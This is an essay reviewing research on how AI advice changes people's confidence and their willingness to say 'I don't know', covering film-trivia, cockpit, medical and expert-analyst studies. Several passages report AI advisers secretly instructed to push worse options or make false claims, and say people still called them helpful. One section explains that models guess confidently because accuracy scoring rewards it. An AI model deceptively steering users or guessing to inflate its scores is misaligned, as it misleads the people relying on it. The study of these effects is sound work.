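AI can't account for all of this, because people often overestimate themselves without help. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, but with AI the pattern flattened or disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* explains this by how people judge their ability. The quality of their work is a fair guide when they work without tools. But with AI, a novice can produce the same polished answer as an expert, so the answer no longer helps her judge how well she understands the problem.

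Most participants sent ChatGPT no more than one message per problem, and many pasted in the problem and accepted the solution. When these people estimated their score, they were mostly estimating how good ChatGPT was at the test. If they trusted it too much, their estimates would have been too high even if they did not overrate their own reasoning. People who knew more about AI were also more overconfident, according to Aalto University. Perhaps they had mostly seen it succeed, though one might have expected them to know how often it makes mistakes.

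These results make it more plausible that the film participants were overconfident and didn't just use the rating scale loosely. The Aalto participants had to estimate a score, which has a definite right answer, and they still overestimated it. The film participants' error was much larger, at 66 points on a 100-point scale when there were no stakes, but their adviser was also much worse.

### When access makes people decline more often

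In an experiment at the University of Waterloo, people said "I don't know" more often when they had access to the internet. Evan Risko, one of the researchers, explains in Serious Science's *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that participants saw general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and reported whether they thought they knew the answer. If merely having a source of answers lowered people's threshold for answering, internet access should have made them say "I don't know" less often.

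University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* offers a possible reason. With the web at hand, someone who says she doesn't know can look up the answer and satisfy her curiosity. Declining then has a value of its own, V, and she should answer only if answering is worth more than that:

p > (L + V) ÷ (G + L)

The person in the earlier example gains 7 from being right and loses 3 from being wrong. If looking up the answer is worth 2 to her, her threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but she has a better reason to say "I don't know".

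In the film experiments, declining brought no such reward. People could ask the AI before deciding whether to answer, so by the time they could type "I don't know", most already had an answer in front of them. An AI that offered help only after someone had declined might therefore make "I don't know" more common.

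## Would it happen with better AI, other questions or other people?

All five experiments used the same six film questions, and the participants came from one paid survey website, mostly in the United States. Marcoccia and colleagues don't report their ages, their education or how much they normally used AI. Nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents by answering, and almost all the advice was wrong.

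The researchers still expect the same effect on any subject where an AI readily gives a confident answer, because they attribute it to the fluent answer, not the topic. They add that the effect held for questions about films ranging from widely seen to obscure.

This argument depends on why participants copied the AI. If they trusted it, the effect should be weaker on subjects where people have often seen chatbots fail. If they wanted to get through a 30p survey, it should be weaker among people who need a correct answer. The range of films doesn't help much, because the published tables average over all six questions and readers can't compare the famous films with the obscure ones. Every question also depends on remembering a detail, whereas on other subjects people can check a sum on the spot or recognise a false statement about their own job.

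The size of the drop also depends on how often people would decline to answer without AI. In most of the experiments, participants who answered film questions without AI declined about a third of them. On a subject where people decline one question in twenty, AI can't lower the rate by more than five percentage points.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people often follow wrong AI advice on subjects other than films. Other researchers have found this with logic puzzles, physics questions and the choice of a fitness tracker.

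### What leading models answered

On 9 July 2026, six days before posting the preprint, Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models their six questions. They write that the models were often correct but all got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong. By the paper's list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three clearly right.

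| Question | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the pirate ship | Sea monster or dragon (right) | Dragon (right) | No single animal, because it varies (unclear) |
| Agatha's hairstyle | Milkmaid braids (right) | Crown braid (right) | Milkmaid braids (right) |
| Team uniform | Red with white (right) | Red and white (right) | White and red (right) |
| Monica's vehicle | A scooter (wrong) | No car of her own (wrong) | A 2016 Toyota Auris (wrong) |
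| Turtle in *Momo* | Green (right) | Light green (right) | Purple shell, pale skin (wrong) |
| Asenath's pet | A cat (right) | A cat (right) | A cat (right) |

Claude's reply about the pirate ship cites the official Asterix website, according to which the artist changed the figurehead from album to album. If so, the question has no single answer and Claude's reply is arguably better than "a dragon". It is also the only one of the 18 replies in which a model came close to declining to answer. The experiments can't show whether people would say "I don't know" more often after reading a reply like that, because all the stored answers were confident.

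The paper includes only one reply from each model to each question, so another attempt might have gone differently. Still, the check shows how much the results depend on the choice of AI. Someone who copied GPT-5.5 or Gemini every time would have scored 83%, compared with about 28% for people working alone without stakes, and would have won 40 cents under the payment rule. The average confidence rating in Study 2 was 76, which was 66 points too high for people reading Step 3.5 Flash's answers but would have been about 7 points too low for someone copying GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

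### One mistake in twenty

With a reliable AI, it is partly a good thing if people stop saying "I don't know". Consider an adviser that is right 95% of the time and a person who, when working alone, does as well as the Study 3 baseline without stakes. Out of 1,000 questions, she would answer 278 correctly and 405 wrongly, and decline the other 317. If she copies the adviser on all of them, and its mistakes are spread evenly, this is the result:

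| What she would have done alone | Questions | Right after copying | Wrong after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 278 | 264 | 14 |
| Answered wrongly | 405 | 385 | 20 |
| Declined | 317 | 301 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

She now makes 50 mistakes instead of 405. She never says "I don't know", but there is little reason to regret that, because she answers correctly in 301 of the 317 cases where she would have said it.

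The remaining 50 mistakes are harder to find. In the film experiments, someone who checked a single AI answer would almost certainly have found an error. With the 95% adviser, she could check ten answers and still have a 60% chance of finding no errors. Checking also pays less. If a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one costs ten, correcting a mistake is worth 20 cents. Only one answer in twenty is wrong, so each check is worth a cent on average, and she may sensibly decide not to check. But if a mistake costs $100, each check is worth at least $5.

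Her own memory also becomes less useful for catching the AI's mistakes. In the earlier example, Carla had to choose between her own answer, "cat", and the AI's "falcon". If she is 80% sure of "cat" and thinks the AI is right 75% of the time, she should keep her answer. If she thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives "falcon" a 79% chance of being right and "cat" 17%, so she should type "falcon". Under the assumptions of that example, a person should keep her own answer only if she is surer of it than she is of the AI. As the AI becomes more reliable, fewer people have good enough reason to contradict it when it is wrong.

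The table may also underestimate how many of the adviser's mistakes replace an "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues looked for details that are largely missing from text on the internet, because models tend to make up answers about them, and people often don't know those details either. If most of the adviser's 50 mistakes concern such details, many more than 16 of them will replace an "I don't know".

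The authors say it is untested whether AI advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much. It probably would in an experiment like this one, since the participants had no feedback and couldn't easily tell a good adviser from a bad one. It is harder to predict whether people who have used a good adviser for months would still say "I don't know" on the rare occasions when they should.

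### Puzzles that people can solve

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people were given reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

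Some of the 1,372 participants could consult an AI chatbot while they worked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. People consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost put accuracy at about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, which implies about 46% without AI and 71% when the chatbot was right.

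These two effects give a rough idea of how good an AI must be to help on average. If it is right a share r of the time, the gains and losses cancel out when

25 × r = 15 × (1 − r)

which gives r = 0.375. If people responded to a mixture of right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, an AI that was right more than about 38% of the time would have raised their average accuracy. In the film experiments, the same kind of break-even point was about 28%, the accuracy of people working alone. Step 3.5 Flash's answers were far below it and GPT-5.5's were far above.

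Orland (2026) reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The acceptance rate is a little below the 80% that The Next Web reported. It is also below the nine in ten answers that participants in the film task seem to have copied when nothing was at stake, as one would expect when people can check the answer themselves.

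Shaw and Nave found that people's confidence rose even when they had made mistakes. The rise was 12 points, according to adipod's blog post about the research, *Cognitive Surrender*. The film participants' confidence rose by 46 points when nothing was at stake. They had less information to base an answer on when they worked alone, so the AI's answer had a greater effect on their confidence.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. The pay and feedback may have made people follow the faulty chatbot less, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. How often people followed wrong answers also depended on how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. Averages over all participants, like those in the film experiments, may therefore hide large differences between people.

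Shaw and Nave's results support the view that people copy wrong AI answers outside film trivia too, but Shaw and Nave didn't test whether AI advice makes people say "I don't know" less often.

### When people can see that the AI is wrong

The closest later test of AI reliability is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). They varied how often the AI was right and whether people found out. Their questions had two options and nobody could decline to answer, so the study did not repeat the film experiments.

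Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Then they discussed five of the questions with an AI. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular option and allowed it to make false claims. During the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

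In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Each participant had been very unsure about their fifth question, so some would have switched to the other option anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have done so by chance. The always-wrong AI therefore persuaded fewer people than the 61% suggests, but it still persuaded some, even though they had seen it fail four times and the instructions had warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

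Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. Across the whole project, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These figures are lower than those from the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about.

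This is the best reason to expect that people would also stop saying "I don't know" with a reliable AI. The film participants received no feedback, so if they behaved like these students, the AI's actual accuracy had little effect on them. It also suggests that the film results would have been different if people had seen the correct answer after each question. More of them might have ignored the AI by the sixth question, though Jones and colleagues can't show whether they would have guessed or declined to answer instead.

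The students' confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The film participants ended up equally confident. But part of the students' increase has nothing to do with the AI. For each person, the researchers had picked a question with an unusually low confidence rating, and such ratings tend to rise when people rate the same thing again.

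Conversations also persuaded people more than one-line hints did, so participants in the film experiments might have been even more likely to give in if they could have argued with the AI about Asenath's cat. People followed AI advisers more often than human ones, 83% of the time against 65%. The film experiments didn't compare the two.

### Choices in everyday life

In September, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment on more personal questions, which Nonalgorithmic describes in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the experiment, 233 people rated four ways of dealing with a situation, consulted an AI and then rated the options again. Some decisions were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. In each case, the researchers had designed one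 option to be the best.

Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. They increased preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 points in the emotional ones. At least three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The smaller effect on emotional decisions is a reason to doubt Marcoccia and colleagues' suggestion that subject matter is irrelevant. People know more about their own friends than about fitness trackers, so they may have had stronger opinions to weigh against the advice.

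### Do experts defer too?

The film participants were not film experts, and professionals might rely less on AI in their own field. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in a trial for the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an AI agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

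Fifty analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. They faced four choices between reasonable methods, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a side.

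Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

None of these choices had a wrong answer, so the 86% is not an error rate. An analyst who measures yield per hectare because the agent suggested it has not made a mistake, unlike a film participant who types "falcon". The analyst may also have had no preference, and then it is sensible to accept a good argument for one of two sound methods. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst took a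 position. When analysts already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. These switches are better evidence of deference because the analysts gave up opinions they had expressed, though they may have found the agent's arguments convincing.

The choices also affected the final recommendations. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of them from the agent's four assigned sides alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also favoured a random side on the recommendation itself. This moved the analysts by 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = .069).

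Even without a hidden instruction, an agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, KIberblick reports. If many teams use the same agent, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This can happen even if the AI makes no errors, and neither a score based on correct answers nor a count of "I don't know" replies would detect it.

The agent also helped. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The analysts' deference is therefore easier to defend than that of the film participants, because the agent was good at much of the work.

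Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though with 50 people the researchers could have detected only large differences. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Expertise seems to help more when there are errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with differing knowledge of data science thought aloud while they completed a hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the test. Similarly, someone who knows the film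 *Joseph: King of Dreams* well could notice the mistake when she reads about a falcon, but even an expert has no mistake to notice when choosing between two sound methods.

### When AI advice makes people less sure

Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld found the opposite effect on confidence in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Salvador (2026) describes the procedure in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Participants each had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the player had given in return. They rated their confidence, saw what looked like an AI's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's, and then made a new prediction.

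People were less confident after seeing the advice, especially those who rejected it. A participant could therefore keep her answer and still feel less sure of it. Some people in the film experiments may have reacted this way too, even though the average results showed wrong answers and high confidence. The researchers couldn't tell, because they didn't measure confidence before the advice.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who were sure. They seem to have used their confidence to decide how much to listen, as the weighing in Carla's example requires. Among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, being sure or unsure made less difference to whether they followed the advice. The experiment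 had no group without advice, though, so some of the fall in confidence might have come from thinking about the question again.

The two results are compatible because the players in the money game had just committed to a prediction that the advice contradicted, while many film participants had no answer in mind until the advice gave them one. Jones and colleagues found both patterns in the same people. Confidence rose from 21% to 76% on the questions they had been very unsure about, and fell from 91% to 86% on those they had been very sure about. Picking out extreme ratings explains part of both changes, but their directions fit this explanation.

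People reject some AI advice on moral questions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in which people revised their judgments of everyday moral dilemmas after receiving advice. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model, and how much it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they found it. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons may have made people less likely to follow the advice.

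Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply on its own and accept it if it seems good enough. That would explain much of what happened in the film experiments. "A falcon" is a plausible pet for an Egyptian noblewoman to someone who hasn't seen the film. An absurd answer would probably have brought back some "I don't know" replies. A bare recommendation also worked as well as one with good reasons, at least on moral questions, which counts a little against the idea that polished wording produced the effect.

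The main differences between the experiments are whether people had an answer before they saw the advice and whether the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Own view recorded before advice? | Was the advice right? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | Almost never | "I don't know" nearly disappeared and confidence rose |
| Shaw and Nave | No | On some problems | People accepted about 73% of faulty answers, and confidence rose |
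| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Always, half the time or never | Its record mattered only when people had feedback |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Only on some decisions | Both options were reasonable | Analysts followed the agent 86% of the time |
| Soleimanof and Neufeld | Yes | Deliberately different from the person's own estimate | Confidence fell, most among those who rejected the advice |
| Landes and colleagues | Yes | No agreed answer | People followed advice unless the reasons were absurd |

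The film experiments are the only ones in the table designed around the option to decline. Jones and colleagues made people choose between two answers, and Soleimanof and Neufeld asked everyone for an amount of money. A player who lost confidence in her prediction might have preferred to say "I don't know", but she had to enter a number. If she had been free to decline, advice that contradicted her might have made her more likely to do so. Marcoccia and colleagues say one would normally expect conflicting advice to have this effect.

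## Is this automation bias, and do the known remedies work?

Marcoccia and colleagues link their results to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, largely in simulated cockpits, and have tried several remedies. They designed these for people who had instruments to check, so the same remedies may not get people to admit they don't know something like the colour of a cartoon turtle.

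### Two kinds of error in the cockpit

People who rely too much on automation make two kinds of error. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because a fire warning light comes on, even though every other instrument reads normal. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, like a pilot who overlooks falling oil pressure because no alarm sounded.

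In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watch four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

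On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Blind faith doesn't explain these errors, because the students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They also had a reliable gauge or map on the same screen.

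The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The film participants, by contrast, received advice that was wrong nearly every time.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both kinds of error to attention. They say complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A student who is busy with the joystick looks at the gauges less often. The aid catches most problems, so she rarely suffers for it and has less and less reason to look. Even when she does look, she may see a gauge that contradicts the aid and hardly think about it. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat complacency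 and automation bias as overlapping. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice doesn't cure complacency and that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

### How well the film task fits

| | Skitka's flight task | The film experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Students followed 3.9 of 6 wrong instructions | Participants seem to have copied most of the wrong answers they saw |
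| Missing what the aid didn't flag | Students missed 2.4 of 6 events | Not tested |
| Independent evidence | Gauges and a map, which students knew to be accurate | Memory, and perhaps the web |
| Knowledge of the aid's reliability | A warning that it could fail | No feedback on its answers |
| Competing tasks | Several at once | None |
| Record of whether people checked | Not direct, but the evidence was on the screen | None |

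Participants who typed "falcon" because the AI suggested it made something like a commission error. But unlike a student who ignored a gauge that would have settled the matter, a participant who had never seen *Joseph: King of Dreams* had no evidence to weigh against the suggestion. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record whether people verified the advice, so they can't say whether vigilance fell. Some participants may even have been careful, searching the web and relying on the AI only after they found nothing about the pet.

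Complacency fits less well. The film participants had one question in front of them and no joystick task to distract them. They also had little chance to become complacent during the experiment, because nobody told them that the AI's earlier answers had been right. Any trust they had in it probably predated the experiment.

The experiments didn't test for omission errors, because the AI was used to answer questions, not to monitor for problems. The event planners in Colombatto and colleagues' study made an error closer to omission when they left out steps that the researchers had removed from the AI's plan.

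Whether the film results show automation bias also depends on the definition. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The film results fit that definition if participants trusted the AI more than they had reason to. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it more strictly, as using automated cues as a shortcut that replaces "vigilant information seeking and processing". To apply that definition, researchers would have to show that participants gave up checking they would otherwise have done. The lost correct answers suggest that some participants stopped consulting their memory, but many others had nothing in memory to consult.

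### What counting "I don't know" adds

In the flight task, students could either press a button or not. Not pressing it counted as saying nothing was wrong, so they had no way to report that they weren't sure.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Farah all read that Asenath's pet is a falcon, and all three doubt it. Dora types "falcon" anyway, Emil types "dog" and Farah types "I don't know". All three get zero for accuracy. Counting commission errors would separate Dora from the other two, but only counting suspended judgments would separate Farah, who held back because she doubted the advice, from Emil, who gave a different wrong answer.

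The count measures whether people acted on doubt, but not whether they had any, because someone who firmly believes in the falcon types the same word as Dora. It also misses some resistance, since a person who rejects the falcon and correctly types "cat" adds nothing to the suspension rate. The count is most informative alongside accuracy and a confidence rating.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

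Doctors can check advice against a patient's symptoms or a scan, so experiments with them more closely resemble conditions in a cockpit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half were offered the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

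| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18 points |

Both differences are much larger than chance would be likely to produce. They also understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the whole difference came from the other three, and the flawed group's reasoning scores on those three would have been about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. The film experiments included a baseline without AI, which allows that comparison for their participants.

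Radiologists have also followed wrong suggestions with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

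| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped, so wrong ones did less harm than the table implies. Still, this is a much clearer case of automation bias than the film experiments, because the radiologists had a scan to examine, the training to read it, and a run of good suggestions that gave them a reason to relax. Experience protected them only partly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written cases, also found that training level had a marked protective effect, but it included only 20 residents, too few to measure the effect precisely.

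*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot. It compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's output directly. But the notes would look just as similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, and nobody had planted errors in its output. The result is therefore reassuring about ordinary use but provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

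Doctors can express "I don't know" by ordering another test or asking a colleague. The Pakistani trial counted sensible next steps only as part of the overall reasoning score, and the mammogram figures count correct ratings. So the results don't show whether wrong advice made doctors less willing to withhold judgment.

### Making people answer for their mistakes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in 2000. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel in their own study, where stakes led people to rely on the AI less and overrule it more often.

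The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues placed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but conscientious pilots may do both regardless of what anyone demands. The demands may have added little because professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

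Of the remedies discussed here, only money, tested in the film experiments, has direct evidence that it gets people with AI to say "I don't know" more often. When reminders were on the screen, having money at stake raised the rate of "I don't know" answers among people with AI by about 6 percentage points. This closed roughly a sixth of the gap between them and people who had the same stakes but no AI.

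Larger stakes or the prospect of embarrassment might do more. Someone who has to explain a mistake to a colleague can't hide it as easily as a ten-cent loss. Accountability could also backfire. The payment rule let people decline to answer without losing money, but a helpline worker whose manager counts unanswered questions has a reason to pass on whatever the AI suggests. To bring back "I don't know", an employer would have to treat it as better than a wrong answer.

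### Answering first, or waiting

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

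The film experiments already included one of these designs. In Studies 1a to 3, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. This didn't keep them saying "I don't know", because they asked nearly every time.

Making people answer before they see the AI's advice seems more promising, since people tend to stay close to an estimate they have committed to. But it works by giving them a position to defend. Someone who starts with "I don't know" has no such position and may switch as soon as the AI offers an answer. Jones and colleagues' students recorded their answers before talking to the AI, and many still switched on questions they were unsure about.

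Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has reduced errors, but nobody has shown that it restores their willingness to say "I don't know". It would at least leave a record of their first answer. If a nurse first enters "not sure" and then enters a confident dose that matches the AI's, a colleague can see that her confidence came from the AI and check that dose first.

### Teaching people where models fail

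The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Wrong recommendations still misled them, so 20 hours of general instruction isn't enough to prevent the problem. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every physician took it.

Older research suggests that more specific teaching has a partial effect. A training experiment from Skitka's project, published in 2000, reported that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that an alarm hasn't gone off. The result is mildly encouraging for film questions, where the danger is a wrong answer on the screen.

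Showing people an AI's mistakes may work better than telling them it can make mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's track record made a clear difference only to people who learned the correct answers. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines the two approaches, with a lecture on AI's abilities and limits followed by practice with a chatbot.

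The content of the lesson matters too, because a general warning can make people less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and the warning makes someone overrule it on one question in ten, chosen roughly at random. If she is right 40% of the time on her own, her accuracy drops from 95% to 89.5%. She would do better to learn that models often make up visual details from little-known films, because she could then doubt the AI about the turtle and still believe it about the capital of France.

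Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether such teaching would get people to say "I don't know" again. The experiments above don't settle this either, because they measured errors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of it. This rule was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.

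Awareness may not be enough. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that human review of AI output works only if the reviewers are effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

### AI that admits doubt

All these remedies leave the AI's confident answer on the screen, but developers could instead make the answer express uncertainty. In an experiment with 404 people and medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that participants agreed with an AI less often, and were right more often, when it began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The researchers measured agreement and accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether these phrases make people more likely to say "I don't know".

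Models rarely express such doubt by default. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, offers an explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their argument starts with a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern would give it a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should make up wrong dates for at least about a fifth of them. The obscure film details are facts of this kind.

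Developers train models further to remove such errors, but they mostly judge the result by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of guessing each of 1,000 answers correctly would score about 300 points if it always guessed, while making about 700 false statements. It would score nothing if it always said "I don't know", so developers who pick the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

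Penalizing wrong answers changes this. If a model gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, by the same break-even rule that applied to the film participants. The guessing model would then score 300 − 700 = −400 points, and the model that declined would win with zero.

The right penalty depends on the situation, because a wrong film fact matters less than a wrong limit for the number of people in a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline. They tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would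 have done better to decline every question. The film participants made the same mistake when they had money at stake.

The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if the answers differed. This reduced errors, but it lowered the models' scores under ordinary accuracy scoring and raised them only when the questions stated a penalty. The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring rule would reward. The researchers didn't train models under both rules to see whether they guessed less, so the explanation is plausible but not fully tested.

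Marcoccia and colleagues cite a paper by Kalai and colleagues for their claim that a language model must always produce an output. But Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to how models are trained and scored, rather than to an inherent defect. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

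### How often do models decline?

*AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, uses much the same scoring as the film experiments. A right answer raises a model's score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining leaves it unchanged. The score runs from −100 to 100 and equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the score from the percentage of right answers therefore gives the percentage of wrong ones, and the model declined at most the remaining questions.

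| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
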